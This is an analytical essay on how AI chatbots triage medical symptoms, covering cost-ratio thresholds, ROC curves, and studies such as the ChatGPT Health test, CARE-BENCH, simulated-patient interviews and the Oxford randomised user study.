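Let p be the probability that a person is having an emergency. Let the harm of an unnecessary trip to hospital be 1 and the harm of a missed emergency be r. We call r the harm ratio, since one missed emergency is as bad as r unnecessary trips. We assume for now that correct advice does no harm.

If the chatbot tells the person to wait, the expected cost is p × r. If it sends them to hospital, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Hospital is the better advice when

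1 − p < p × r, which rearranges to p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

| Cost ratio (r) | Send to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

With a 4% chance of a heart attack, the man should wait if r is 10 and go to hospital if r is 100. The advice changes at r = 24.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a person's threshold how much worse they consider a missed case than an unnecessary intervention. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

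A patient who receives correct advice and reaches hospital in time may still die. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, allow for this by replacing the harm of missing a case with the benefit of detecting it. In their example of ovarian cancer, they estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms 5% of the women who have it. The benefit of detection is therefore 80 percentage points, or 16 times the harm of unnecessary surgery, so the risk threshold for surgery is 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%. Ignoring the 15% would have given a ratio of 19 and a threshold of 5%.

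That correction is small, but it could be large for other conditions. Even if a disease is terrible, catching it tonight has little benefit when hospital treatment tonight is hardly better than treatment on Thursday, so the ratio is small too.

### The curve of sensitivity against false alarms

Wynants and colleagues use real data to show how much the choice of threshold matters. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The table compares four thresholds applied to the same estimates.

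| Threshold | Implied ratio | Cancers flagged | Benign tumours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 98% | 39% |
| 10% | 9 | 97% | 30% |
| 20% | 4 | 93% | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 76% | 10% |

The model contains the same information about tumours in every row. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a risk model has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the threshold.

Researchers plot such results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For triage, the vertical axis is emergency sensitivity, the share of true emergencies the chatbot sends to emergency care. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-emergencies it sends there. A chatbot that sends nobody to hospital is at the bottom left, and one that sends everybody is at the top right. Lowering the threshold moves a chatbot up and to the right along its curve, so it catches more emergencies and raises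 more false alarms. Getting better at telling emergencies from other cases moves the curve itself towards the top left.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures that ability as the probability that a randomly chosen emergency receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A chatbot can have an AUC of 0.99 and still miss most emergencies if its threshold is too high.

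### Asking models for a probability and a decision

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the messages from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT Health missed emergencies because it recognised them poorly or because it had a high threshold for sending someone to hospital.

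The researchers put each message to a model several times, in separate conversations. One message is from a 58-year-old ex-smoker who has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. In one conversation, the model had to give only the probability, between 0 and 1, that he needed emergency care. In another, it had to answer yes or no to whether he should go to the emergency department immediately. Other versions of the yes-or-no question stated a cost ratio, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. The seven ratios ran from 1:100 to 100:1. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, for a total of 18 configurations.

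They then looked for the probability above which each configuration tended to answer yes, and converted it into a cost ratio, r. For example, a model that answers yes whenever its own estimate exceeds about 9% behaves as if r were 10. A single threshold generally reproduced 80 to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

The main analysis used 576 messages, of which 64 were emergencies. It excluded 384 messages about patients for whom the original physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models ranked the remaining cases very well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. When no ratio was stated, other models caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates from 12 to 28%.

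The default ratios all favoured avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and some strongly. They varied with both the model and its level of reasoning, so someone who switches a chatbot from a quick mode to a slower one may unknowingly get advice based on a different threshold.

Stating a ratio usually moved the advice in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their advice. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their advice in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but by less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models a threshold, such as 0.09, had much the same effect as giving them the ratio.

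### How much of ChatGPT Health's failure was the threshold

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. They couldn't rerun the original product, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Instead, they used its underlying model, GPT-5-mini, whose decisions matched the published ones more closely than any other model's did. They also caution that this preference does not explain all the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's curve predicts at the same false-alarm rate.

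The second caveat seems more damaging than they allow. Lowering a referral threshold reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms. Yet some other models caught nearly twice as many emergencies as ChatGPT Health, with only slightly higher false-alarm rates. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold alone would rarely achieve that. GPT-5-mini also favoured caution when the prompt stated no ratio, so the lack of a stated ratio can't be the whole explanation either.

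Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent threshold. How the question is asked may also matter, because a yes-or-no question doesn't allow the answer "24 to 48 hours", which ChatGPT Health chose in every case it missed.

All 64 emergencies behind the high AUCs are also versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so the AUCs show only that the models can rank those two conditions above the study's less urgent ones. A wider analysis of 1,248 messages, which added textbook emergencies and the disputed cases, is better evidence because it covers more conditions. Its AUCs at high reasoning were still good, at 0.88 to 0.94.

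Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the physicians had called such cases emergencies. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of having an emergency, but only 5% of them have one. If the model sends people to hospital whenever its estimate exceeds 30%, its apparent cost ratio is about 2, but it is in effect sending people with a 5% risk, which implies a ratio of 19. The recovered ratios therefore compare a model's decisions with its own estimates, but they don't measure how many needless visits its advice actually trades for each emergency.

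Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital review a modest sample of cases, decide on a cost ratio, and find the threshold at which a particular model gives the lowest total cost on those cases. The model's estimate of 30% need not match a real risk of 30%, as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its estimates and real risk stays stable.

### Similar rankings, different boundaries

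The psychiatric test of 15 chatbots provides separate evidence on thresholds, using four urgency levels instead of a yes-or-no decision. Weilnhammer and colleagues measured how well each chatbot ranked the vignettes by urgency, regardless of the levels it assigned, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The most accurate chatbots were not clearly better at ordering the cases. The 15 chatbots differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries between levels.

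If that is right, renaming a chatbot's answers should improve its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers "within 24 to 48 hours" for nearly every patient who could wait a week. Reading that answer as "within a week" would correct many errors without changing how the chatbot assesses patients. The researchers worked out the best set of changes for each chatbot, always keeping the levels in order. They then applied the changes to the chatbots' replies to newly written messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy for the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none became worse at detecting emergencies.

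Renaming alone raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, which is strong evidence that misplaced boundaries cause many of the errors. But the new messages described the same 112 patients, so the rules may work less well on other patients. Renaming also can't separate two patients if a chatbot gave both the same answer, which is one reason accuracy stayed well below 100%.

Doctors differ in how well they recognise serious cases and in how readily they transfer patients. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, asked 168 American emergency physicians to manage 30 written injury cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer to a trauma centre. The physicians varied widely in both respects, and on average they were poor at telling the two kinds of case apart and reluctant to transfer patients. The median physician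 under-triaged 80% of the serious cases, although this figure includes cases where the physician delayed a transfer to get a scan.

A threshold measured in a test may not hold in practice. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, compared physicians' decisions in an online simulation with their decisions about real patients. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, skill at telling serious from minor injuries in the simulation was moderately related to the same skill at work. Their thresholds in the simulation and at work were not clearly related, though the study had records for only 38 physicians. Chatbots' thresholds may also differ between tests and real use, since their advice changes so much with the format of the answer.

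### Ten thousand users

A false-alarm rate of 12% can lead to many unnecessary hospital referrals when few users have emergencies. Suppose 10,000 people describe a symptom to a chatbot, and 1% of them are having an emergency. The chatbot has an emergency sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, close to the better default results in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis. It catches 95 of the 100 emergencies, but also sends 1,188 of the other 9,900 people to hospital unnecessarily.

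The table repeats the calculation for other shares of emergencies. The first row uses the share in that main analysis.

| Share of users with an emergency | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | Unnecessary referrals per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 1,056 | 56 | 1,067 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 475 | 25 | 1,140 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 1,188 | 12.5 |

The chatbot is the same in all three rows. In the test cases, half of the people it sends to hospital need to be there, but when 1% of users have an emergency, only one in 14 does.

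At r = 10, the chatbot's errors in the last row have a weighted total of 5 × 10 + 1,188 = 1,238. A program that told all 10,000 people to stay at home would miss 100 emergencies, for a total of 1,000, so it would rank as better than the chatbot. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking for heart attacks and strokes, which suggests that a ratio of 10, though it sounds cautious, is far lower than most people would choose for life-threatening conditions.

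The average of 12.5 referrals per emergency also understates how many extra referrals it takes to catch the last few emergencies. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 90 emergencies instead of 95 and cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, or 495 unnecessary referrals. The more cautious threshold then catches five more emergencies but leads to 693 more unnecessary referrals, or about 139 for each extra emergency. Someone who would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals to catch one more emergency should prefer the stricter threshold, even though the average of 12.5 is well below 50.

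Not everyone follows the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a triage tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. If the same rate applied to everyone here, the 1,188 unnecessary referrals would lead to about 560 visits, but only about 45 of the 95 people with real emergencies would go. People with real emergencies are probably more likely to go than that, because many of them feel worse.

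### Who should set the ratio

The ratio mostly comes from how a company trains and instructs its model, and few companies state one. Patwardhan and colleagues came closer than most to doing so by presetting limits for Verily's chatbot that others can examine and dispute: 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, 15% for under-triage of non-urgent cases and 30% for over-triage.

Patients have the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they suffer the heart attack if they wrongly stay home and lose the night's sleep if they go unnecessarily. One person would go to hospital for a 1% risk, while another who is caring for a disabled parent might reasonably wait at 5%. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements about such outcomes tend to differ from patients' views, "which ultimately matter more". A chatbot could give the probability and let the user decide, or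 ask how much risk they are willing to take.

A frightened person at midnight is in a poor position to decide how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital trip, and many people have never thought about it. Their choices may also reflect their circumstances more than their values. Someone who would stay home with a 10% risk because of the hospital bill doesn't value their life less than an insured person does. A chatbot that adopted their threshold would build that unfairness into its medical advice.

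Clinicians know better than most patients what a delay can do, but they disagree about how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable to avoid missing an emergency. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch GPs how many they would accept for each patient with a heart attack or a closely related condition. The most common answer, 10 to 25, came from only 26% of the GPs, while 21% said 5 to 10 and 19% said 25 to 50. If these answers reflect how many times worse a GP considers a missed case than an unnecessary referral, a GP who would accept 5 should refer when the risk reaches about 17%, and one who would accept 50 should refer at 2%.

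Most of these GPs also wanted to miss no more than 1% of such cases. Harskamp and colleagues say that GPs using clinical judgement alone could achieve this only by referring almost everyone with chest pain. They add that science can't determine the right ratio and that people outside medicine should help to choose it. Doctors also have a personal reason for caution, since a patient may sue over a missed heart attack but rarely over an unnecessary hospital visit.

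Health services already set thresholds, and they can take into account effects on other people, such as longer queues. Telephone protocols are designed to be very cautious. England's cancer guideline sets the threshold for GP referral at a 3% risk of cancer. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* says this figure approximates the value that the guideline's authors placed on each outcome. It implies that finding one cancer is worth about 32 unnecessary referrals. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* argues against using 3% for every cancer, because tests differ in cost and harm, and delay matters more for some cancers than others. The same objection applies to using one ratio for every symptom that people type into a chatbot.

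Limits on over-triage and under-triage change over time and differ between countries. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for seriously injured patients, the American College of Surgeons accepted over-triage of 25 to 50% in 2006 and 25 to 35% in 2014, while keeping its under-triage limit at 5%. The Dutch under-triage limit is 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. Injuries are presumably no less dangerous in the Netherlands, so the difference probably reflects a choice about how much under-triage to accept.

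The danger is that whoever pays for the visits also chooses how many to allow. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone, and instructed it to take the viewpoint of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. An insurer could just as easily instruct a triage chatbot to take the insurer's viewpoint, and its customers would see only the advice, not the instruction.

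It is probably fairest for a public body to set a cautious default openly, with patients and clinicians involved, and to let users adjust it within limits. This is compatible with Yamin and colleagues' proposal that models ask about unclear priorities or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first.

### The choice already inside a reference answer

Physicians who label a vignette "emergency department now" have judged how likely a dangerous condition is and how much worse it would be to miss it than to send the patient in unnecessarily. They usually record neither judgement. Suppose a panel thinks a patient with a swollen calf has a 3% chance of a dangerous clot and labels the case an emergency. The label implies that the panel considers a missed clot at least 32 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency visit. A chatbot that also put the risk at 3% but used a ratio of 20 would advise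 an appointment tomorrow. The study would count this as under-triage, even though the chatbot and the panel gave the same estimate of risk.

This also complicates Yamin and colleagues' method. They asked models for the probability that a person "needs" emergency care and checked the answers against physicians' labels. Nearly every doctor would say that the man with a 4% chance of a heart attack needs emergency care, so a model could defensibly answer either 4% or close to 100%. With a cost ratio of 10, he would stay at home under the first answer and go to hospital under the second. The second answer already includes the doctors' caution, so applying a cost ratio to it adds caution a second time.

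Their wider analysis counted the 384 disputed messages as emergencies. That change of label would turn about 279 of ChatGPT Health's "24 to 48 hours" replies from correct answers into missed emergencies.

A panel could make its choice explicit by recording, for each vignette, the chance of serious harm if the person waits and the number of unnecessary visits it would accept to prevent one such harm. Researchers could then check a chatbot's estimate of the danger separately from its advice, and recalculate its error rates for readers who prefer a different ratio.

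## Advice given with missing information and to real users

A panel can estimate the risk in a vignette because the vignette contains the facts that determine it. In real triage, someone has to gather those facts first. Questions take up much of a telephone triage call, and a chatbot user may begin with only a few words. A test on completed vignettes doesn't measure how well a chatbot gets the missing facts.

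Asking a question first can be better than giving any immediate advice. Suppose 1,000 people type only "I feel dizzy", 20 of them are having an emergency such as a stroke, and one missed emergency is as bad as 100 unnecessary trips to hospital. Telling everyone to stay at home would miss all 20 emergencies, which is as bad as 2,000 unnecessary trips. Sending everyone to hospital would cause 980 unnecessary trips. Now suppose the chatbot first asks about weakness, speech and walking, and 18 of the 20 people with emergencies and 49 of the other 980 report a problem. Sending only those 67 people to hospital would cause 49 unnecessary trips and miss two emergencies, which together are as bad as 249 unnecessary trips.

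The question helps because its answer can change the advice. Hardly any answer would change the advice for crushing chest pain, so a chatbot should recommend an ambulance before it asks anything.

### Cases that unfold in stages

CARE-BENCH tests whether chatbots ask for more information when they should. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from online consultations, mock primary care appointments, and patient messages for which clinicians had written follow-up questions. Each case has one to three stages, and at each stage the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far. In one case, the patient first describes abdominal pain, back pain, and frequent urination. At the second stage, they add that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint whenever they stand up, which makes urgent care the right action. Asking for more information is the right action at 281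 of the 500 first stages, but at only five later ones.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 stages from 123 cases. Each model replied once to the patient's words alone and once with a short instruction to be brief and safe, give the next action, and ask targeted questions only when it needed more information to choose that action. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 58% with the instruction. The researchers' main score, macro-F1, gives the four possible actions equal weight however common they are. It ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it, and ten of the 11 models improved.

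This table shows how often the models chose the right action:

| Right action | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models skipped two thirds of the questions they should have asked, even with an instruction that mentioned questions. Their most common mistake, made in 338 of 814 replies, was to recommend a non-urgent appointment instead. The instruction also made them less likely to recommend self-care.

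Replies outside the 33.5% may also have contained questions, because the researchers counted any reply that recommended seeing a doctor as a recommendation, even if it also asked something. That rule is defensible, since a user who has been told to book an appointment may not bother to answer. The researchers also cut replies off at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which could have removed questions that came at the end.

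ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy user shows how hard such answers are to score. It gives self-care advice and the signs for calling 911, followed by questions about whether the dizziness feels like spinning or faintness and whether the user has eaten and drunk that day, has symptoms such as numbness or slurred speech, and can walk steadily. Hua and colleagues think the questions should have come first, with only brief safety precautions.

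The reply has some merit, because a user with slurred speech can find that sign in the list and call an ambulance without waiting for another message. Conditional advice like this was also common in the free replies from the repeat of the ChatGPT Health test. But the list contains a dozen signs, and the reply also recommends calling 911 if the dizziness is new or severe. Taken literally, that covers almost anyone who has just become dizzy, including people for whom the reply's first paragraph recommends a glass of water.

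CARE-BENCH ranks asking for information as the least urgent of its four actions, so any reply that skips a needed question counts as over-triage, even if it only recommends rest. Skipped questions account for about three fifths of the over-triage by models that had the instruction. At stages with enough information to choose a level of care, the same models' advice was too urgent 15.9% of the time and not urgent enough 17.2% of the time. CARE-BENCH is therefore much weaker evidence that chatbots are overcautious than its overall figures suggest.

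Scoring only the last stage of each case makes the models look better. In the public half of the test, accuracy with the instruction was 73.9% at the last stage and 58.4% across all stages. Part of this gap arises because the last stage seldom calls for a question. The models handled every stage of a case correctly only 34.9% of the time.

The reference answers are weakest for the "ask for more information" cases, on which the main result depends most. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and labels and checked its own drafts. A doctoral candidate in public health then reviewed the cases it had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. Of the 269 labels, 98 came directly from the original clinician's recommendation, but only one of the 74 "ask for more information" labels did. The other 73 rest on a judgement that the patient had left out a necessary fact, and practising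 doctors might sometimes have given advice without it.

GPT-5.5 also classified the replies. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications, and one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%, so classification errors probably don't explain most of the skipped questions.

More medical knowledge may not solve the problem. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that models made fewer errors overall when they had authoritative clinical and procedural information. But having the complete procedure made six of seven models more likely to move on before establishing the patient's situation.

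### Questions that people overlook

A chatbot's questions help only if the user answers them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) invited people to discuss their own health questions with versions of Google's Gemini. The ordinary version asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. But people did not seem to mind being asked. In a first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before answering.

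The second study went less well. The chatbot gave longer answers, with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions or hadn't thought they mattered, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy user put its questions at the very end, so they could easily go unanswered too.

The Google researchers then moved the answer to a side panel and left the questions in the main conversation. In a study, 130 people each used this version and the ordinary one, in random order. They rated the new version as more helpful and better tailored to them. Conversations about symptoms lasted about five turns with the new version and about three with the ordinary one. But participants had no clear preference about which one to use in future. The study measured satisfaction and did not test whether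 the advice was safer.

### Interviewing a simulated patient

In CARE-BENCH, the patient discloses the same facts whatever the model asks. Zhu and colleagues instead tested how much models could find out by asking questions. They created simulated patients from the records of 4,041 emergency department visits. A language model plays each patient and can reveal only facts the records support. The model under test plays the triage clinician. It starts with what a triage nurse would know and has ten rounds of questions to find out the rest.

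The 11 models had collected almost the same share of the available facts after two rounds (19 to 20%) and after six (53 to 54%). Their shares diverged only after they had asked the obvious questions, and ranged from 58% to 68% after ten rounds.

These percentages measure thoroughness more than good judgement. The records contain an average of 7.3 facts about each patient's home medicines and only 1.5 about the main complaint, so a model can score well by asking about medicines. It gets no credit for asking whether a headache came on suddenly if nobody recorded the answer.

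In a second test, every model read the same completed conversations and predicted the Emergency Severity Index level in the patient's record. The table compares five of the models on both tests. The weighted kappa uses quadratic weights.

| Model | Facts found after ten rounds | Weighted kappa with recorded level | Patients under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
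| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 58.1% | 0.40 | 45.3% |

GLM-4.7-Flash found the most facts of all 11 models but was the worst at judging urgency from a completed conversation. Gemma-4-12B tied for finding the fewest facts but judged urgency about as well as GPT-5.6. Testing only one of these abilities would be misleading about such models.

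An under-triage error may only move a patient from level 2 to level 3, which means a longer wait inside the hospital, so the high under-triage rates do not mean that 40% of emergency patients would be told to stay at home. There was also more room for under-triage because the researchers deliberately included many very ill patients. Nearly 48% of the visits were at level 1 or 2, compared with 18% in the Kaiser hospitals. And the recorded level reflects the judgement of staff who could see the patient, whereas the models had only a conversation.

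Severe under-triage, which means placing a level 1 or 2 patient at level 4 or 5, is harder to excuse. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors, but most models that made enough of them to analyse were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. Lower average confidence on these errors is not enough to make confidence a usable warning, because a hospital would also need to know how many correct answers it would have to recheck to catch most of the dangerous ones.

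Other researchers also use simulated patients, which make these experiments cheap and repeatable. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, GPT-5.2 played the patient, powered the triage tool that asked the questions, and served as an automated judge of the result. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 American Medical Association flowcharts, which largely determine what it asks. It followed them correctly in an impressive 99.1% of cases in simulated conversations, but real patients may not answer the question they are asked.

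### The Oxford study

The best evidence on how people use chatbot advice comes from a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five dispositions from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right disposition, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

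The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases on average and named a relevant condition in 94.9%. People using the same models chose the right disposition in at most 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in at most 34.5%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a disposition and significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. Participants tended to underestimate the urgency with or without a chatbot.

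Information was lost both in what participants told the chatbot and in what they took from its replies. The models named a relevant condition in 91 to 99% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66 to 73% of conversations with participants. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

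The second loss was larger, since fewer than half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition can have named one with its help. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. Some of this loss may come from the task itself, because a participant could follow sound advice to go to hospital and still write down the wrong reason.

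People ended up with worse answers about dispositions than the models gave alone. Bean and colleagues did not make the same two-step comparison for these answers, so we don't know how much of the difference came from bad advice and how much from people ignoring good advice.

In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o could have learned the same from the first participant by asking how the headache began. Even without that fact, the advice to lie down was wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needed urgent attention.

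The participants received £2.25 each to imagine having symptoms from a written description, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone in pain. They also couldn't check how they felt when the chatbot asked about something the scenario left out. But unlike many patients, they were calm and had every important fact in front of them. It's unclear whether real patients would do better or worse.

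The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and the companies have since released much stronger ones. Newer models probably give better advice when given all the facts, and some may respond with better questions. We can't tell from the study how much of that improvement reaches the user.

It also did not compare chatbots with clinicians who had to interview the same people. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that doctors are still better at real triage because they spend their careers getting fuller accounts from patients who leave things out. That is plausible for a good doctor with enough time. But the Dutch call handlers who spoke to actors posing as patients asked only about a fifth of the required questions, so human triage may be less thorough than Ranji suggests.

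### Newer tests and real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system, AMIE, on people with real symptoms. AMIE is a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. It interviewed 100 patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, which it uses to choose its questions. It also summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases the researchers analysed.

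A doctor watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one. This is reassuring about how AMIE talks to patients, but it is weak evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. Even for the patients who were included, zero stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Supervising doctors also stepped in three times without stopping the conversation, which is help that a person using a chatbot alone at home would not have had. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

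Two other patients had to leave the study because the problem they really wanted to discuss was not the one recorded for their appointment. Vignettes almost never include this difficulty, since the first complaint they present is nearly always the one that matters.

The study did not measure whether AMIE's advice changed what patients did. All of them already had an appointment, and the researchers did not show them AMIE's treatment plans.

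Other evidence from real patients is limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four suitable studies, published between 2018 and 2024, and every tool in them followed fixed rules. In one of those studies, about half of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies made no prompt emergency visit, so patients often don't follow even clear advice from a tool built for triage.

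Larger datasets now exist, including the one used in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covers 116,890 sessions with the symptom checker Symptomate in 2025. Users chose between a set questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The records include the advice and what users said they intended to do next. They could help measure how often people intend to follow advice, but stated intentions don't show whether users actually sought care. Any difference between the questionnaire and the conversation could also reflect who chose each one.

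*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with NHS 111's online service on ten simulated patients. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies and asked fewer follow-up questions than NHS 111, which missed one emergency. Brown counts asking fewer questions as an advantage, and it may be one for a frightened user. But the CARE-BENCH results suggest that chatbots sometimes ask less because they commit to an answer too early, and ten cases are too few to tell whether that happened here.

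### What a score on complete cases predicts

The Oxford researchers checked whether easier tests could have predicted their results. They gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

Simulated users were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. When GPT-4o played the participants, it chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people. The simulated users also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong. How hard a scenario was for simulated users was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people.

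A model that scores higher on its own may not lead to better results for its users. Tested without users, GPT-4o scored 16 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on disposition, but neither model's users did significantly better than people with a search engine.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a large improvement on complete cases can have a small effect. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90% of emergencies when it has the deciding fact, but in only 30% when that fact is missing. If users supply the fact in 60% of conversations, the advice is right in

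0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

of emergencies. If 80% of those users follow it, and nobody else goes to hospital, 53% of the emergencies get there. Raising the complete-case score from 90% to 98% increases this to 57%. Better questions that bring out the deciding fact in 80% of conversations would increase it to 62%, with no change at all in the complete-case score.

A score on complete cases is still useful for finding failures of judgement. ChatGPT Health usually advised the asthma patient to wait even though the case included low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, so it could have avoided the error without asking a follow-up question. The score also predicts the quality of advice better when the user can reliably supply the facts, as a doctor can after examining a patient. When a member of the public types "I feel dizzy", the score predicts the quality of the advice only if the chatbot asks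 the right questions and the person answers them.

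## Telling unwarranted urgency from reasonable caution

A GP can usually treat a kidney infection with antibiotics, but sometimes the infection spreads to the blood and becomes sepsis. Brown's comparison of two chatbots with NHS 111 online included a patient with flank pain, fever and urinary symptoms but no signs of sepsis. The reference answer was care outside the emergency department. ChatGPT and Gemini both recommended the emergency department, and Brown counted both replies as over-triage. This was the only one of the ten cases in which they didn't match the reference answer. The mismatch doesn't establish that the chatbots manufactured urgency, because it has at least four possible explanations.

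The chatbots may have been more cautious than Brown. ChatGPT mentioned possible warning signs of a serious infection, and Gemini possible kidney damage or sepsis. Brown comments that such advice often reflects potential risk rather than the patient's current condition, but triage always depends on what might happen next. Ramaswamy's team criticised ChatGPT Health for the opposite error of letting a patient wait after recognising mild ketoacidosis. A possible complication justifies a trip to hospital if it is likely enough, and would develop fast enough, to meet the threshold in use.

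The chatbots may also have lacked a relevant fact, which is whether the patient could see a GP promptly. Brown's answer assumes so, since a delay could let the infection progress to sepsis. Neither chatbot had this information, and neither asked for it.

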